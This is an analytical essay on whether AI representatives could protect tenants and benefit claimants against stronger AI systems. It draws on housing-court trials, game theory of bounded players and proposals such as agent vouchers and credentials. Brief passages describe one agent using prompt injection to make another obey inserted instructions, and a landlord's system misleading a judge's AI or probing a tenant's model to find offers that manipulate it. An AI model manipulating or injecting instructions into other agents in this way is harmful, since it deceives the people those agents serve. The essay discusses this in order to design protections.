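When AI ability grows by doubling, a constant lag in time produces a growing gap in ability. Suppose the length of the longest task that the best AI can complete doubles every four months. A landlord uses the best AI, and a tenant's representative is always four months behind it. When the representative can handle a two-hour task, the landlord's system can handle a four-hour one. A year later, those figures are 16 and 32 hours. The landlord's system can still do tasks twice as long, but the difference has grown from two hours to 16.

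It's harder to say how much this would cost the tenant, because a capability index does not measure rent. A lead of 8 points might be worth a lot in one negotiation and nothing in another. The harm also depends on whether a mistake can be fixed later. A tenant whose representative spots a bad clause four months late can have it removed at the next renewal, but a voter whose representative finds a flaw in a new constitution four months after the referendum may never get another chance.

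### When a good-enough agent is enough

Many everyday tasks don't require the best available model. Sharp and colleagues suggest that where the gains from better models taper off, a "good-enough tier" could handle most basic uses, even if the most advanced systems remained better. This is the most promising way for Greenblatt's proposal to work despite a large cognition gap.

An AI representative protects a person best when the task has a fixed answer. Suppose the law caps a deposit at one month's rent, and a landlord has charged a tenant two. Once the tenant's representative has found the rule and the receipt, it has what it needs to make the case. The landlord could have a thousand agents look for an exception, but if none exists, the extra agents won't help. Likewise, suppose a representative has worked out that its principal would be better off moving than paying more than $2,550 a month.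 It can then refuse any higher rent, however sophisticated the landlord's argument is.

A contest is different, because what counts as good enough depends on the opponent. A lawyer who writes a sound brief may still lose to one who writes a better one. The same is true of lobbying, and of efforts to hide or detect fraud. Even if last year's AI systems became free, they might not help the weaker side if the stronger side had moved on to this year's.

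The stakes also limit how much a company will spend on any one person. In the earlier lease example, the landlord and tenant could settle on any rent between $2,075 and $2,550 a month. Better bargaining could gain either of them at most $475 a month, or $5,700 over the year, so a sensible landlord would not spend more than that on computing to win. But the landlord could spend much more on a method it can reuse. If a better negotiating strategy earned an extra $20 a month from each of 4,000 tenants, it would be worth $960,000 a year. A company that sold representatives to tenants could spread its development costs in the same way if enough tenants paid for the product.

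This limit protects people whose individual disputes matter little to the other side, but not a journalist investigating a minister or a family that owns the last plot of land a company needs for a factory. The minister or the company might think it worthwhile to put thousands of agents to work against them, and a representative that handles leases well could be badly outmatched.

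## The case that representatives work only inside protective institutions

Suppose the family that owns the last plot of land has a legal right to keep it that a court will enforce. The company can still use thousands of agents to work out what might tempt or frighten the family into selling. But it can't take the land while they refuse, so their representative mainly has to know about the right and warn them not to sign anything.

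Kulveit reaches a similar conclusion. Besides representatives, he thinks people need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". He doesn't describe its institutions in detail, but others have proposed some, mostly without his question in mind. Most of their designs try to narrow the cognition gap by giving people better agents or keeping stronger agents away from them. An institution can also leave the gap as it is and limit what the stronger side can win, as the court does for the family.

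### A basic agent for everyone

Krier suggests that governments or charities could provide a basic agent to people who can't afford one, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. They could issue vouchers that people spend with a provider of their choice, as Sweden does for schools. Krier would make the vouchers generous for democratic decisions, healthcare and education, but wouldn't have them cover a dispute over garage parking. Alternatively, everyone could get an allowance of computing credits to use as they like, so that officials don't have to decide which needs are essential. He thinks a mixture might work best.

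A tenant could use such a voucher to appeal a refused benefit claim, and a basic agent may be enough if the rule is clear.

It would help her less in a contest. Krier expects the programme to stay affordable because the price of agents will fall towards zero. But a lower price helps both sides. Suppose a tenant has a $50 voucher and her landlord spends $5,000 on the same dispute. If the price of computing halves, each of them can buy twice as much, and the landlord can still buy a hundred times as much as she can. A government could raise the voucher, but it would have to keep raising it as long as landlords kept spending more. It could also cut the voucher in a bad budget year, or after losing too many appeals, without repealing anyone's rights.

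### Keeping stronger agents out

An institution could stop the landlord from using a stronger agent against the tenant, instead of giving her a stronger one. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* proposes that agents carry credentials, certificates that list what an agent can do, which tools it has and who answers for its actions. Agents would deal with one another through clearinghouses, independent services that check for fraud and manipulation and give people some recourse. A user could then tell an agent to transact only with agents of the same capability level. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, who wrote the paper, think this might help prevent an arms race.

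*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a security reason for a similar rule. A stronger agent may be better at prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into a text so that the agent reading it obeys them. Users might therefore want their agents to deal only with agents that are no stronger. If everyone followed this rule, only equally strong agents could deal with each other.

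A certifier would have to measure that strength. Chan and colleagues point out that users can modify a model after its developer releases it. The certifier would therefore probably have to study records of what the agent has done, and nobody yet knows how to do that while protecting the user's privacy. The certifier might also be incompetent or captured. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not carry out the checks it claimed to. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

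Even an accurate certificate would describe only the agent that negotiates. A landlord could send a certified agent of modest ability and have a much stronger system write its instructions beforehand. The rule would have to cover preparation too, which is much harder for an outsider to observe.

The tenant also has to be able to bear the consequences of refusing. If her agent won't talk to the landlord's agent, she may have to move, and a benefit claimant can't take the claim to another ministry. The other side can refuse too. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that current American law gives online platforms wide freedom to block users' agents. Matching would therefore protect people better as a legal duty on firms and public agencies than as a setting that each user chooses.

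### Steering which agents people choose

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose that a mediator, such as the platform hosting the negotiation, intervene before it starts, when each party is choosing its agent. They treat this choice as a separate game, because how well an agent does depends on which agent it meets. The mediator could ban some agents, subsidise others or recommend a particular pair.

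One of their examples shows why the mediator's aim matters. Two parties negotiate a contract, and each can use an expensive model or a cheap one. The second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the deal more efficient and gives that party more bargaining power. Without a mediator, both choose the cheap model and the second party adds the tool. Each gets a payoff of 3.90, for a total of 7.80. If the mediator bans the tool, both still choose the cheap model and the total rises to 8.47, but the first party gets 4.62 and the second only 3.85. If the first party is a landlord and the second a tenant, the mediator has increased total welfare by preventing the tenant from looking up market rents.

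Madmon and Tennenholtz also tried mediation on existing data from bargaining between 13 language models. When they restricted both parties to Google's Gemini models, except one older version, the parties' combined payoff rose by about 11 per cent. It rose by about 30 per cent when the mediator recommended pairs of models and offered vouchers to parties if both followed the advice. The vouchers would cost about a tenth of the parties' original combined payoff.

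The mediator needs good information to do this. If the older Gemini model had stayed on the list, the parties could have settled into an equilibrium worse than having no mediator. The mediator also needs control over the models that people use, but a property company that runs its own systems might negotiate elsewhere.

These figures measure the parties' combined payoff, not how they divided it. Madmon and Tennenholtz say a mediator could pursue fairness with the same methods, for example by penalising large differences between the two payoffs. That version would be much more useful to a tenant, but the platform has little reason to choose it if landlords are its paying customers.

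### Equal budgets

A government could also give everyone's representative the same amount to spend. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adapts an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people dividing resources through an auction in which everybody starts with the same amount of money. In the paper's version, each user receives an equal amount of a special currency, which their agent uses to bid for shared resources such as computing power, private datasets and priority for urgent tasks.

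The auction is meant to pass what Dworkin called the envy test, which requires that nobody prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose a tenant and her neighbour each have 100 credits. The tenant has an eviction hearing tomorrow, so her agent spends 80 credits on computing tonight, when it is expensive. The neighbour's agent waits for the weekend, when the same computing costs 10, and spends the rest on access to a medical database. The tenant could have bought what her neighbour bought, but the hearing mattered more to her, so the auction passes the test.

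Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. Equal budgets would then still lead to unequal results. People who have no agent, or don't want one in the market, would need some other way to be heard.

Equal budgets among citizens also do little about companies, which are half of the problem Kulveit describes. A landlord with no credits could still buy computing with ordinary money unless the auction covered nearly all computing. If people could sell their credits, a tenant short of rent might sell hers, possibly to her landlord. Tomašev and colleagues say regulators would have to control such exchanges to keep them from undermining the currency's purpose.

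### A parliament of equal agents

A commenter on Kulveit's post goes further than any of these proposals and proposes that the government assign every citizen an equally powerful AI, which each person could adjust to their own values. These representatives would debate under established rules in something like a giant parliament. This is the same commenter who expected powerful and reckless people to pull ahead, so the scheme would also ban the free-for-all in private AI.

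This would remove the cognition gap between citizens, at least inside the parliament. But whoever controlled the agenda could keep rent control from being debated, however well the tenants' representatives argued. A majority could also vote to take something from a minority, even if both sides had equally clever agents.

The ban would be harder to accept, because a government that could stop everyone else from running powerful AI would need to inspect a great many computers, and its own ministries would probably want an exemption. If they got one, the largest remaining gap would be between citizens and their government. In general, the proposals seem to narrow the gap only by giving government more control. A voucher scheme gives officials little control over anyone's agent but leaves most of the gap in place. Giving everybody equal agents would require an authority strong enough to enforce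 that equality.

### Tenants with lawyers

Kulveit's comparison is a lawsuit against a large company. People sometimes win such cases against better lawyers, because a judge decides and the law gives both sides the same procedural rights. Randomised trials in housing courts provide good evidence of how much an advocate helps in that setting. A 1993 study of New York City's Housing Court estimated that 98 per cent of landlords had a lawyer, compared with only 12 per cent of tenants.

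That September, Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues began recruiting low-income tenants facing eviction over unpaid rent from the queue at the court in Manhattan, for the trial reported in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (2001). After interviewing each tenant, an assistant opened a numbered envelope containing the tenant's assignment, which was either to a programme of volunteer lawyers or back to the same place in the queue. Each group had 134 tenants. Many of the volunteers came from the city's largest law firms. They were not housing specialists, but they had basic training and help from legal aid staff.

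The court issued judgments against 32 per cent of the tenants assigned to the programme and 52 per cent of the others. In the first group, 16 per cent defaulted or failed to appear, compared with 28 per cent in the second. These figures understate the effect of having a lawyer, because only 56 per cent of the first group got one, while 4 per cent of the second group found their own. Assignment to the programme thus raised representation by 52 percentage points and cut adverse judgments by 20. If the programme helped only by providing lawyers, having one cut the risk of a judgment by about 38 points (20 divided by 0.52). Seron and colleagues also found larger effects when they made a similar correction.

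Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy later ran two trials in Massachusetts that were more demanding because tenants in both groups could get some legal help. In the District Court trial, almost all tenants had a lawyer's help with their court papers, and a randomly chosen group was also offered full representation. J-PAL's *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance in a District Court* gives the sample as 129 cases. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports that about two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the rest.

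Their other trial, mostly in a specialist Housing Court, found no such benefit. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) compared 85 occupants who were offered full representation with 99 who could use a "lawyer for the day", who could help them negotiate in the hallway or in mediation but did not argue in court. The first group received an average of 12.4 hours of lawyers' time and the second an estimated 1.7 hours. Yet the two groups did about equally well on almost every measure, including whether people kept their homes and what they had to pay.

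The Housing Court trial was small and could have missed a moderate benefit, but it should have been able to detect an effect as large as the one in the District Court. The two settings therefore probably differed in some way. Greiner and colleagues describe the District Court programme as one that sought tenants out, screened their cases and fought aggressively. The Housing Court programme, by their account, waited for tenants to come forward, and its lawyers concentrated on making deals.

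The Housing Court also gave lawyers little chance to contest cases. Of the 137 disputes that reached litigation, only seven had a hearing on the evidence, and the parties settled nearly all the rest. Greiner and colleagues compare this with a 1972 study of lawyers for young people accused of crimes in two courts. The offer of a lawyer reduced findings of delinquency from 56 to 40 per cent in one court but made no visible difference in the other. This was apparently because the second court's proceedings were informal and its judges discouraged lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights.

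### From lawyers to AI

The New York trial is encouraging for anyone who expects to have a modest representative. The volunteers were new to housing law and faced landlords who almost always had lawyers, but they still made a large difference, partly because a housing case gives a tenant specific rights to use. In Massachusetts, for example, a tenant who serves formal requests for information within a week of the landlord's filing automatically postpones the trial by two weeks. A better lawyer for the landlord can't argue that rule away, and a cheap AI representative could prepare the requests in seconds.

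The Housing Court result could be good or bad news for AI representatives. A little early help may provide most of the benefit, in which case a basic agent might be nearly as useful as a full legal team. Or extra skill may be of little use in a court that pushes nearly everyone to settle. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

None of the trials tested Kulveit's claim directly. They varied how much help the tenant had, but not how strong the landlord's side was, and no group of tenants had to bargain without a court. The trials therefore cannot separate what the lawyers contributed from what the judges and the law contributed. In New York, the cases also went to three judges with a reputation for fairness and for helping people without lawyers.

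Everyone in these courtrooms was human, so the judge could follow either lawyer's argument and notice when one of them was bluffing. A landlord's AI system might produce ten thousand pages of plausible argument, which the judge would need another AI to read. If the landlord's system could mislead the judge's, the court would no longer make up for the tenant's weaker representative. Courts may therefore need strong AI at least as much as tenants do.

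Giving representatives to everyone could also change how landlords behave, which a small trial would not show. New York City later began offering free lawyers in housing court to tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line. *The effects of legal representation on tenant outcomes in housing court* used the programme's gradual introduction to show that tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to lose the right to their homes, and that courts ordered them to pay less.

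But Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, found that listed rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years of the programme's arrival. New tenants pay that increase whether or not they ever need a lawyer. If AI representatives made evictions slower and more expensive, landlords might raise rents in the same way. The representatives would still help people in court, but tenants as a whole would gain less than the court results suggest.

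### Who would control the protection

The commenter on Greenblatt's post who saw no good time for representatives to arrive also doubts that any system for giving everyone a loyal AI would survive. Somebody would have to train the models to put their users first, and pay to run them for people whose labour no longer had any value. People already in power would see the system as a threat and try to take it over or dismantle it. For example, a government could require every representative to obey the law before its user, which would sound reasonable, and then rewrite the law.

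If a new law made it an offence to "obstruct" a review of benefit payments, every law-abiding representative would stop drafting appeals against the reviews, even though nobody had tampered with the models. This is hard to guard against because representatives should obey the law. Krier makes the law the outermost limit on an agent's loyalty, so that no agent will help its user commit fraud or attack a hospital's computers. Few people would want their neighbours to have agents without that limit.

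The reply was again that powerful people want different laws and need allies, so some of them would defend the system. The commenter who made it still expected corruption and thought middlemen would try to take a share of any public money, but also thought the system's defenders could win the struggle over it.

This reply is most convincing when one of the rivals needs ordinary people. An opposition party that hopes to win the next election has a good reason to stop the government from rewriting everyone's representative. But powerful groups can compete fiercely and still agree that benefits cost too much, in which case their rivalry would do little for a claimant.

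The claimant's case is the hardest because the state would refuse the claim, write the rules, employ the judge, and pay for the claimant's representative. Yet governments sometimes pay people to oppose them. In 1963 the US Supreme Court held that defendants too poor to hire a lawyer have a right to one in criminal cases where they risk prison, so public money pays for lawyers who argue against public prosecutors. That right exists because a court could impose it and governments obeyed. Greiner and colleagues note that no such general right exists in civil cases, which include evictions.

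Some designs would be harder to capture than others. If the government ran everyone's representative, one update could change them all at once. If people instead used vouchers to pay for a representative, officials would have to pressure many competing providers, although a change in the law would still bind all of them. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* recommends that democracies build public AI to prevent corporate or political control. If such a model had open weights, people could keep their own copies, and a later government could not retrain them. But within months those copies would fall behind the systems the government used.

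Kulveit's answer therefore depends on a state that serves its citizens, which gradual disempowerment puts at risk. Representatives could help people defend such a state, and the state could protect the representatives, but neither can do much once the other has failed. These protections would probably be easiest to set up while governments still depend on their citizens' work and taxes, which is also when the protections seem least urgent.

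## What theory says about bargaining between unequal minds

How much protection people need depends partly on what a party can gain by out-thinking the other side. Game theorists don't have the complete theory of this that Kulveit would like, but they have settled some simple cases. In the simplest, a party gains nothing from extra thinking.

### A coin that nobody can outguess

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. Suppose a landlord's AI system wins a dollar from a tenant if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. If the tenant picks each side herself, the system can study her choices and notice, for example, that she rarely shows heads three times in a row. But if she flips a fair coin every time, the system will match it half the time and win nothing on average, even if it puts 30,000 agents to work on predicting her next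 flip.

The tenant has a safe strategy, meaning one that guarantees her a certain average result against any opponent, however much cognition the landlord buys. The strategy takes almost no computation, and she doesn't have to understand the landlord or even watch what the landlord does.

The weaker player needs fresh randomness as the game continues. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that equilibrium play in repeated zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, requires randomness in proportion to the number of rounds. She therefore can't flip a coin ten times and repeat the sequence forever. An AI representative can easily supply the randomness she needs. Halpern and Pass (2014) point out in *Algorithmic Rationality* that a sequence only has to look random to an opponent who will use a limited amount of computation to predict it. Ordinary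 encryption software produces such sequences in a fraction of a second, and nobody knows a practical way to predict them.

Some games have a safe strategy that takes a great deal of computing to find. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The strategy-stealing argument proves that the first player can always win, but it doesn't show how. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The computing needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step up in board size, so the largest board needed more than 100,000 times as much as the smallest. A tenant could have enough computing to play perfectly on a small board, while only her landlord had enough for a much larger one.

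Bargaining over a lease is harder still, because nobody can list all the possible moves. The landlord's system can propose a clause that the tenant's representative has never seen, and the clause's value may depend on facts that only the landlord knows. Flipping a coin over each clause would mean agreeing to some terrible ones. The nearest thing to a safe strategy is to refuse any rent above $2,550 a month, the point at which moving becomes cheaper, but a landlord who won every argument could charge her exactly that every year. Even this limit won't protect her if her representative misjudges an offer, and a stronger system may be good at writing offers that are easy to misjudge.

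### How much larger a mind has to be

Game theorists often represent a limited mind as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state determines a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. For example, a three-state machine could play heads, heads, tails in a loop and restart the loop whenever it lost. A machine with more states has more memory and can follow more complicated patterns. The players may choose their machines at random before the game, but the machines can't randomize once it starts.

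Ben-Porath (1993) proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that as two machines playing a repeated zero-sum game both grow, the value of the game approaches its value in a single round between unlimited players. This holds even if one machine's size is a polynomial of the other's, such as its square or its tenth power. In matching pennies, the larger machine's average winnings therefore shrink towards zero. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, restates the theorem as covering any size advantage that grows more slowly than exponentially.

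An exponential advantage does help. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, showed that in matching pennies, a machine with roughly 2ᵏ states can predict almost every move of a machine with k states. This success does not begin suddenly at 2ᵏ, since a machine with about 1.999ᵏ states still wins nearly every round. Makarov proved that about 2ᵏ states, multiplied by a much smaller factor, are enough to win all but finitely many rounds against every k-state machine, and that substantially fewer than 2ᵏ are too few. These results describe large machines in the limit, but they suggest how large an advantage is needed. Against a tenant's machine with 100 states, the landlord's machine would need around 10³⁰ states, while a thousandfold advantage would give it only 100,000.

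The larger machine wins by trial and error. In Ben-Porath's construction, it plays the best reply to one particular small machine. A loss shows that the opponent is a different machine, so the larger machine switches to the best reply to the next candidate. There are about 10²⁴ ways to build a ten-state machine for matching pennies, but Makarov's version doesn't have to distinguish them all, because many of them lose to the same sequence of moves.

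A small machine is safe only as long as the opponent doesn't know which machine it is. A landlord that knows exactly which 100-state machine the tenant uses can beat it with 100 states, or with 10,000 if it knows everything except the machine's starting state. AI representatives could be similarly exposed, because many tenants would probably use the same few models. The landlord could subscribe to the tenant's model, test a thousand opening offers on it, and send her the one that worked best. It still wouldn't know her private instructions, but it would have much less to guess.

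Outguessing someone also takes time. Neyman and Spencer report that even an unlimited opponent can beat a k-state machine nearly every round only if the game lasts long enough. Many more than k log k rounds are enough, and Neyman has conjectured that the opponent gains almost nothing in a game with far fewer rounds than k log k. A landlord who negotiates with one tenant once a year would hardly have time to learn anything. But if all the tenants in 4,000 flats used the same model, the landlord could learn from 4,000 negotiations a year. Tenants might therefore be safer if they used different representatives, even if none was especially capable.

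This doesn't show that a thousandfold cognition gap is harmless. The number of states measures memory, not skill at inventing a new clause or argument. The strongest results also concern zero-sum games, but bargaining can benefit both sides, as when a landlord and tenant renew a lease.

Neyman and Spencer describe which long-run results can be equilibria in games where both sides can gain and the stronger side's machine is exponentially larger. An achievable result can be an equilibrium if and only if each side gets at least what it could secure if the stronger side saw the weaker side's every move in advance. The cognition gap therefore worsens the weaker side's worst case, but it doesn't determine where in the range the two sides end up. This partly answers Kulveit's third question. Equilibria that are good for the weaker side may well exist, but the theory doesn't ensure that the players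 will settle on one.

### How a weaker player can gain

Gilboa and Samet, in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), matched a player who has to use a finite automaton against an opponent with no limits. In a zero-sum game, the unlimited player can eventually limit any automaton to the best result it could guarantee if its opponent foresaw its moves. In matching pennies, the automaton then loses round after round. But in some other games the weaker player can "blackmail" the stronger one, hence the paper's subtitle, "The Tyranny of the Weak".

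In the game of chicken, a very simple player can beat one with unlimited computing power because the simple player can't adapt and its opponent can. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 10. Suppose they play many times, and one driver is a one-state machine that always goes straight. The unlimited driver may crash into it a few times before working out that it will never swerve. After that, the unlimited driver's best option is to swerve every time, losing 1 point a round while the machine gains 1.

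Gilboa and Samet showed that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whichever automaton it faces. In effect, it learns how the automaton works and then plays the best reply. The weaker player can foresee this and choose an automaton to which the best reply is to give in. The theorem applies to connected automata, which the opponent can always move from any state to any other. An automaton that punished a move forever would not be connected, and the unlimited player could do itself lasting harm by testing it.

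People can get the same advantage by making a commitment that the other side can see and nobody can easily undo. The standard example is a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Similarly, a tenant's representative could publish a rule that it will refuse any rent above $2,200, with no way for anyone to change the rule during the talks. If the tenant left, the landlord would average only $2,075 a month, so accepting $2,200 is better than losing her. If the rule is credible, a more powerful system gives the landlord no advantage, because the landlord can only accept or refuse.

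But the landlord can also commit, by advertising a rent of $2,500 and giving its leasing software no power to change it. The tenant would then be better off paying that rent than moving. If both sides commit and neither gives way, she moves out and both are worse off than at either rent.

The landlord's commitment is probably more credible. If it gave way to one tenant, 4,000 others might demand the same, so everyone can see why it would stand firm. It may also commit first, or ignore messages from tenants' agents. A tenant who obviously can't find another home will struggle to convince anyone that she will leave. An ultimatum from a benefit claimant is even less likely to work, since the ministry loses little if the claimant goes without the benefit.

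A clever opponent can also easily exploit a fixed rule. A landlord who knows that the representative will accept any rent up to $2,200 can offer $2,200 and add $300 in monthly fees. The tenant could extend the rule to cover fees, but the landlord could then move the cost into repairs or the deposit. Commitment helps a weaker side most when the rule can cover everything that matters.

### When thinking costs something

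Standard game theory assumes that thinking uses no resources. In Halpern and Pass's model, each player chooses a computer program, and the computation needed to run it reduces the player's payoff.

In one of their examples, a single player has to decide whether a very long number is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and giving up earns $1. Under traditional theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. But a sensible player gives up once the computing costs more than the extra dollar. A tenant's representative might likewise give up on analysing a 90-page lease and ask for a standard form whose problems are already familiar. A landlord with cheaper computing could afford to analyse every page.

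Choosing at random can also stop protecting a player when computation reduces payoffs. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random is safe. But if randomising lowers a player's payoff, each player prefers a fixed move, which the other can then beat. Halpern and Pass show that this version of the game has no equilibrium, although equilibria exist under natural conditions, such as when randomising carries no penalty.

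Some limits on thinking help people cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other loses 5. When they play a known number of rounds, standard theory predicts that both will always defect. They have nothing to lose by defecting in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Pass show that if using memory reduces a player's payoff and the players value later rounds less, both may play tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. To cheat at the end, a player would have to keep count of the rounds, and in a long game the gain from cheating would be smaller than the loss from using memory to count.

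Suppose now that a landlord can use memory freely but a tenant can't, so she plays tit for tat for 100 rounds. The landlord's best reply is to cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round. The landlord earns 302 points and the tenant earns 292, whereas each would have earned 300 if both had kept cooperating. She loses less than 3 per cent to the cognition gap, because tit for tat would have punished any earlier defection. She could lose much more in a game where a single defection was ruinous.

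Exploiting people also takes some reasoning, because the stronger side has to work out who is weak. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) tested this with students at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine. One player proposed how to share money and could favour one of two partners at the other's expense. In one-round games, students who tried to exploit the weaker partner could tell which one that was. In three-round games, which take more reasoning, proposals that exploited one partner targeted the weak and the strong about equally often. Complicated rules may therefore protect people from one another, but an AI system that can do the reasoning could remove that protection.

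Kulveit's group has begun work on a more general theory in a workshop paper he co-authored, *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak et al., 2024). In its framework, each agent has beliefs about how events will unfold and preferences about how they should. Free energy measures the mismatch between the two, and each agent acts to minimize it. When all the agents in an interaction do this at once, they are in a free-energy equilibrium. The agents can differ in how rational they are, and some can have mistaken beliefs about the world.

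In related models, a single number expresses how rational an agent is. *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (2018), which applies similar mathematics to financial markets, explains that an agent with a high number can search at length for a better plan, while an agent with a number near zero sticks to the plan it started with. Suppose an agent begins with no preference between two leases, one worth $100 a month more than the other. In a common version of the model, with payoffs counted in hundreds of dollars, the agent picks the better lease half the time if its number is 0, 73 per cent of the time if it is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time if it is 5.

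Researchers can use a framework like this to state Kulveit's third question precisely, but they haven't answered it. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) notes that a game typically has many equilibria, and that play may settle on one where a few agents control the others in ways that harm them. It leaves for future work what makes some equilibria better for society than others and how to steer towards the better ones.

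### Checking a stronger party's claims

A weaker mind can often check an answer that it could never have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone who is told 83 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute, whether or not they trust the person who told them.

Some claims can be checked this way only by asking questions. Suppose a seller tells a colour-blind buyer that two balls, which look identical to her, are red and green. She hides them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. If the colours differ, the seller can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical, the seller has to guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. The test again protects the buyer because the seller can't predict the coin.

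Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. A weak verifier puts random questions to a much stronger prover, which may be dishonest, and almost always catches a false claim. Around 1990, computer scientists proved that such a verifier can check any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if settling it would take an astronomically long time. This includes claims about who can force a win from a given position in Hex, so a player who would lose every game to a champion program could still use this method to expose a false claim about who was winning.

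All of this requires a claim with an exact, formal meaning. Suppose the rent on a three-year lease starts at $2,400 a month and rises with inflation each year, by at least 3 per cent and at most 5. The landlord's system claims that the tenant will never pay more than $90,792 in total rent. Her representative can check the worst case, in which the rent rises 5 per cent each year, to $2,520 and then $2,646 a month. Twelve months at each of the three rents comes to $90,792, so her representative can confirm the claim even if the landlord's system is much more powerful.

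Suppose the lease also makes the tenant pay "reasonable costs" for damage caused by misuse. The landlord's system says that this is standard wording and nothing to worry about. Calculation can't confirm that, because the cost depends on what the landlord will call misuse and what a court would call reasonable. Whether the lease suits her is even harder to check, because that depends on her plans, her health and what else she could rent. On these questions, the representative has to weigh arguments from a system that may be much better at arguing than it is.

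A formal check also covers only what the landlord's system has claimed. It can confirm the arithmetic about future rent and miss that building work will start under the tenant's window in March. Her representative also has to translate the lease into formulas, and a cleverly worded clause could cause a mistake.

Still, checking can help the weaker side if it can refuse whatever it can't check. A representative could ask the landlord to replace "reasonable costs" with a price list and a yearly maximum, and reject the clause otherwise. The landlord would then have the difficult job of making its offer clear. This works only if the tenant can do without the flat, or if the law requires landlords to write leases that way.

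### What a thousandfold advantage is worth

Many disputes don't offer a safe strategy, a useful commitment or a claim to check. A simple formula can describe them as contests. If a is the weaker side's cognition and b is the stronger side's, the weaker side's chance of winning is

aᵐ / (aᵐ + bᵐ)

The exponent m measures how much extra cognition improves a side's odds. If m is 0, extra cognition makes no difference and each side wins half the time. If m is 1, the odds equal the ratio of cognition, so a side with twice as much wins two-thirds of the time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares such contests to a lottery in which each side holds tickets in proportion to its strength and one random draw decides the winner. In several board games, strength grows as a power of the computing used in training, which combined with the lottery gives the formula above.

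Suppose the landlord has 1,000 times as much cognition as the tenant, and whoever wins the contest sets the rent at their preferred end of the range from $2,075 to $2,550. If they had equal cognition, the rent would average about $2,313.

| Return on extra cognition (m) | Tenant's chance of winning | Average rent | Largest gap that leaves her a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $2,550 | 3 times |
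| 0.3 | 11% | $2,497 | 39 times |
| 0.1 | 33% | $2,391 | 59,000 times |

At m = 1, the tenant has practically no chance, and a voucher that doubled her cognition would barely help. At m = 0.1, she wins a third of the time despite the landlord's thousandfold advantage. Her chance also falls much more slowly as the gap grows. If the landlord's advantage rose to about a millionfold, her chance would fall from 33 to 20 per cent at m = 0.1, compared with a fall from 11 to less than 2 per cent at m = 0.3.

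Hex is near the unfavourable end. Jones found that a program with twice as much computing as its opponent won roughly two-thirds of their games, so m is about 1. He noticed that the result would be much the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computing and the highest number won, as if each program had a pool of strategies and the better strategy won. He cautioned that the match might be a coincidence. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, put the exponent for Jones's data at roughly 1.3 and found much smaller exponents for Connect Four and Pentago. Because m differs that much between board games, its value for Hex may not apply to leases.

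The return may be lower for tasks where the main aim is to avoid mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate on a fixed task takes roughly 90 times as much training computing. If a side's strength in a negotiation were inversely proportional to its error rate, m would be about 0.15, and the tenant would win about 26 per cent of the time against a thousandfold advantage in computing. Tying strength to error rate is a big assumption, because a negotiator can make no mistakes and still miss the best argument.

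The formula also breaks down once a side can't improve. In Hex, extra computing stops helping when a program plays perfectly. Fogelson and colleagues show more generally that if performance has an upper limit, developers with small fixed budgets eventually catch up with those who spend exponentially more. This result assumes that better hardware and methods reach everyone, and the gap can widen for a long time before it closes. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human chess champion, so a bigger computer doesn't help with that. Similarly, a modest representative might be all a tenant needs against a human letting agent.

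If only the best performer wins, though, even a tiny lead can be decisive. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. The same could happen when thirty people apply for one flat and the landlord takes the best application. Even if all the applicants had excellent representatives, the flat would go to someone whose representative was slightly better. Contests like these correspond to a very high m in the formula.

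Cognition also depends on the quality of a model and how long it runs, and one can partly replace the other. In Jones's Hex experiments, a program trained with a tenth of its rival's computing power could play as well if it used about 15 times as much during the game. A tenant with an older model could therefore partly close the gap by letting it run longer, at least until the extra time stopped helping.

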